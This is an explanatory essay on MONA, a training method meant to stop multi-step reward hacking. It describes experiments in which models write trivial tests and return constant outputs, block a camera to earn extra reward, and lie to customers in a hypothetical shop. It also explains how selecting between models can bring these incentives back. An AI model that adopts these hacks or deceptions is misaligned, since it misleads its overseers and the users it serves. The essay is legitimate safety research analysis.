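Both methods received the same rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning passed the reward for the code back to the turn where the model wrote the tests, while MONA trained that turn only on the judge's score. The researchers ran each method ten times and measured the code's true quality with separate, high-quality tests that the model never saw.

Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned a higher reward than models trained with MONA, but their code did worse on the hidden tests.

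In the sample transcripts, both kinds of model were making fewer obvious mistakes after 300 to 400 training steps. But for a problem about capitalising the first and last letters of each word, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tried whole sentences and a string containing just a space. By about step 500, the ordinary model was testing a sorting function ten times with the same already sorted list, and its code passed every test by returning the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Later, the ordinary model settled on repeating one test ten times and writing code that always returned a constant.

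The repeated test was valid and correct, so the judge deducted nothing for it. Even useless tests would have lowered the model's reward by at most 0.1, apart from small formatting penalties. The model could recover that 0.1 by passing ten percentage points more of the tests.

MONA's judge didn't reward broad coverage either, so the variety in the MONA model's tests must have come mostly from how the model already wrote tests. MONA preserved that variety because it gave the model no incentive to write tests differently. According to Farquhar and colleagues, both kinds of model tried the hack during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

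Two features of the setup may have affected the size of the difference. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, because otherwise it was too good to improve. They think this subtly changed what the model tried during training. The length penalty also favoured trivial code, which they say probably strengthened the hack.

This experiment comes closer than any dialogue study to varying only credit assignment while measuring a harmful early move. It varied whether the later reward reached the first step at all, so it provides little evidence about whether the model would have learned the hack faster with a more precise critic. None of the paper's experiments involves a conversation with a user or measures anyone's beliefs. The easy tests resemble a deceptive setup move because they increase the reward only at the next step, but they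 distort an automatic score rather than mislead a person.

In a second setting, where the model reviewed loan applications, ordinary training again led to a multi-step hack that MONA avoided.

### A camera that a box can block

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The designers want one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects one going in. But the agent gets a reward of 1 for every box, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

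Here the researchers varied the training horizon, which is how many steps of future reward counted toward each action. With a one-step horizon and good approval, the agent did what the designers wanted. As the horizon grew, blocking the camera became more common. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent learned the hack only at longer horizons.

They also tested poor forecasts by adding random noise to the approval, which they had calculated from a policy that behaves as intended. With more noise, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, it did the task without hacking at some horizon. Without approval, it needed a longer horizon to solve the task, though it avoided the hack better than with very noisy approval. Random noise is a mild test, because a real overseer's mistakes may all favour the same kind of message.

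In another version, the researchers trained neural networks with PPO, ten times with ordinary training and ten times with MONA. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the final rates from the researchers' released data. Ordinary PPO ended with 91.5 per cent hacking and 7.7 per cent intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9 per cent intended behaviour. Heath's calculation confirms the published contrast, but it uses data from the original training runs, not new ones.

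To check whether MONA worked only because the agent rarely came across the hack, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always hacked. MONA removed the hacking in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. The researchers plotted the best of three runs and say the others looked similar. The approval came from a policy that never hacked, so it scored other behaviour above hacking. MONA wouldn't remove a lie in the same way if the overseer scored it no differently from the truth.

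### Approval that depends on what happened

An overseer could forecast more accurately by letting the model finish the task and looking at the result. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan setting by having a frozen model complete the task after the first step. They used the result as the approval for that step, in place of a judge's opinion. The multi-step hack returned, even though training still optimized one step at a time.

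REFUEL and CollabLLM also measure a turn by playing out sampled endings. Suppose a developer used the average score of such endings as the approval. Then

$$r^I(s_t,a)+r^A(s_t,a)=r(s_t,a)+\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{l\ge1}r_{t+l}\,\Big|\,s_t,a\Big]=Q^\pi(s_t,a)$$

which is what ordinary reinforcement learning without a discount would use. The update looks only at the current turn's reward, but that reward now contains the future. In the five-turn shop, the false claim would have its advantage of $+0.09$ back. If each round sampled endings from the latest policy, training would follow the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning.

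Using a frozen model to finish the conversations removes part of the problem. Suppose the frozen assistant rarely lies to trusting customers. Friendly advice at turn 1 then gets almost no credit for sales from such lies, even if the assistant in training now tells them regularly, so the advice and the lies can no longer reinforce each other. But a false claim about the battery still gets credit for sales, because customers who believe it buy more often from the frozen assistant too, even without a later lie.

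Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The risks in the second column are based on their discussion.

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer imagines completing the task themselves | Rejects good steps that the overseer couldn't follow up |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the model continues | The overseer may be wrong or misled by the step itself |
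| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | It may foresee the reward from a hack and score the step highly |
| The overseer completes the task in a simulator | The step may nudge the overseer into completing the hack |
| The model completes the task in a simulator | Close to ordinary training, apart from what the simulator leaves out |
| The overseer uses the real outcome | Identical to ordinary training |

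They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, and used it in their main experiments with language models.

If the overseer's approval perfectly forecasts later reward, meaning it equals the value of the next state under the policy that earns the most reward, MONA produces a policy that earns just as much. So short-sighted training isn't enough to make a model safe. In the shop, an overseer who predicted sales perfectly and cared about nothing else would approve the lie. MONA helps only to the extent that the overseer's idea of a good message differs from whatever raises the final score.

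MONA therefore conflicts with the remedy of Liang and colleagues, in which simulated shoppers rated advice in hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight ratings can reduce flattery and similar faults, but object that they reward a model for influencing the later outcome. They prefer to keep rewards based on the overseer's foresight and address single-step faults in other ways, such as giving human judges help from AI.

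The better approach for a given lie depends on what each evaluator can find out. If the inspection report reliably reaches the customer, hindsight evaluation exposes the false battery claim, while a foresight evaluator who never sees the report may miss it. But if the assistant can keep the report from the customer, hindsight evaluation rewards it for doing so.

For the same reason, even one step of hindsight may be risky in dialogue. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah wrote a blog post, *MONA*, with the same short title as the paper, and were asked there about agents that use computers. One of them replied that the overseer should probably see the immediate result of each action, to avoid simple mistakes such as clicking the wrong link. In a conversation, the immediate result is the customer's reply, and a customer who believes a lie about the battery may reply with obvious relief.

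### How much the overseer has to understand

A model trained with MONA can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably have rejected it. The same limit would apply to an honest opening question that helps customers for reasons nobody has worked out.

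The researchers argue that the loss is worth accepting when developers can't trust their measure of the outcome. Most tasks, unlike Go, lack a perfectly specified reward, so an incomprehensible strategy that scores well may be excellent or may be exploiting the score. They also prove that MONA can improve on an expert. If the approval for each step is a forecast of the result if the expert took over afterwards, the trained policy does at least as well as the expert throughout. It can choose better individual steps than the expert would, as long as the forecast rates those steps higher.

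One reader of the blog post asked why the overseer shouldn't simply choose the actions. An author answered that the true quality of the work rose during MONA training, so the trained model was better than the one it started from. The author conceded that the programming experiment doesn't settle the question, because the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer but hadn't told the judge to be a bad judge. Another reader asked for results on tasks that the researchers hadn't chosen because they allowed reward hacks. The authors had tried some more realistic settings but had struggled to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models, and the core team had since moved to other projects.

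Another experiment, a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected two bidding agents to learn to take turns winning at very low prices under ordinary training, and expected MONA to prevent this. The agents sometimes tried to coordinate but never settled on this strategy under either method, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it.

Heath, an independent researcher, studied what happens when the overseer has to be learned. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples from Camera Dropbox, one to predict the intended behaviour and the other to predict the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best reported run with adjusted probabilities, the agent did not hack, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time.

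That result doesn't show that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails to get even one box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original PPO runs, and mostly ran each setting once. Longer training might have produced the intended behaviour or brought back the hack. Nobody seems to have published another direct test of MONA since, or repeated the language-model experiments.

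Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they judged that those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could usually notice reward hacking and change the reward. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor. They worried that ordinary training against a weak monitor teaches a model to get past it.

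### Flattery and borrowed habits

MONA does not prevent deception that earns reward within a single turn. Farquhar and colleagues give flattery as an example, because a reply that matches the user's opinions can earn a high rating immediately. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings mostly learned this kind of behaviour. With user ratings as the immediate reward, MONA would have kept these incentives and removed only the extra credit that a first reply got from the next reply's rating.

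The programming experiment also allowed a single-step hack. Instead of choosing easy tests, the model could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. According to the blog post, it sometimes did this, but the answers were long and the length penalty outweighed the reward they gained.

The size of a step therefore matters. One message is the natural step in dialogue, but a model can build trust in the first paragraph of a long message and exploit it in the last. The researchers advise making each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate and too small to do unacceptable harm on its own.

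A model may also have learned a deceptive strategy in earlier training. Language models are trained on plenty of sales talk, and removing the reward for a tactic doesn't make a model unlearn it. The negotiators trained by Hua and colleagues, for instance, made many more claims about the market after learning to imitate example negotiations, before reinforcement learning began. If the overseer can't tell such claims from honest ones, MONA should leave their frequency roughly unchanged.

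Farquhar and colleagues raise a more speculative possibility in the post. A model might reason about its own goals and choose a message that commits it to a plan for later turns. MONA's reward doesn't encourage this, but the training isn't guaranteed to prevent it. A model trained only to predict the next token can still write a coherent paragraph, so short-sighted training doesn't mean a model can't plan.

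### When short-sighted training looks ahead

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether short-sighted training reliably produces short-sighted behaviour. Their agent repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, in effect playing against its own previous choice. Defecting added 0.5 to its reward in the current round, while cooperating added 1 in the next round. The discount factor was zero, so the agent should have learned to defect.

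Agents trained with REINFORCE alone almost always defected. When the researchers added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, agents in large populations often learned to cooperate. Each agent's own updates still ignored the next round, but agents that cooperated in one round benefited in the next, so they scored well and the program copied them.

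Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate, failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It couldn't see its previous choice and usually repeated it, so it credited its current choice with the effect of the last one. Most of its cooperative rounds followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defections followed defection and earned $-0.5$. If its previous choice had been random, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating $-0.5$.

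A dialogue model can read its own earlier messages, so it should be less prone to that confusion. Selection between models is harder to avoid. Suppose the shop trains ten assistants with MONA and keeps the one that sells most. An assistant that lies in 20 per cent of conversations sells to 52 per cent of customers, compared with 50 per cent for an honest one. Over 10,000 test conversations each, that gap is nearly three standard errors, so the shop will usually prefer the lying assistant to an honest one. By choosing on final sales, the shop would then favour early lies, even though the final sale was never used to train any single turn. Nobody seems to have tested this with MONA, but developers routinely compare finished models by how well they perform.

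Krueger and colleagues proposed moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that one agent's investment benefits the next agent. The swapping brought cooperation close to its original level in most of their simple tests. It worked poorly in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and by more.
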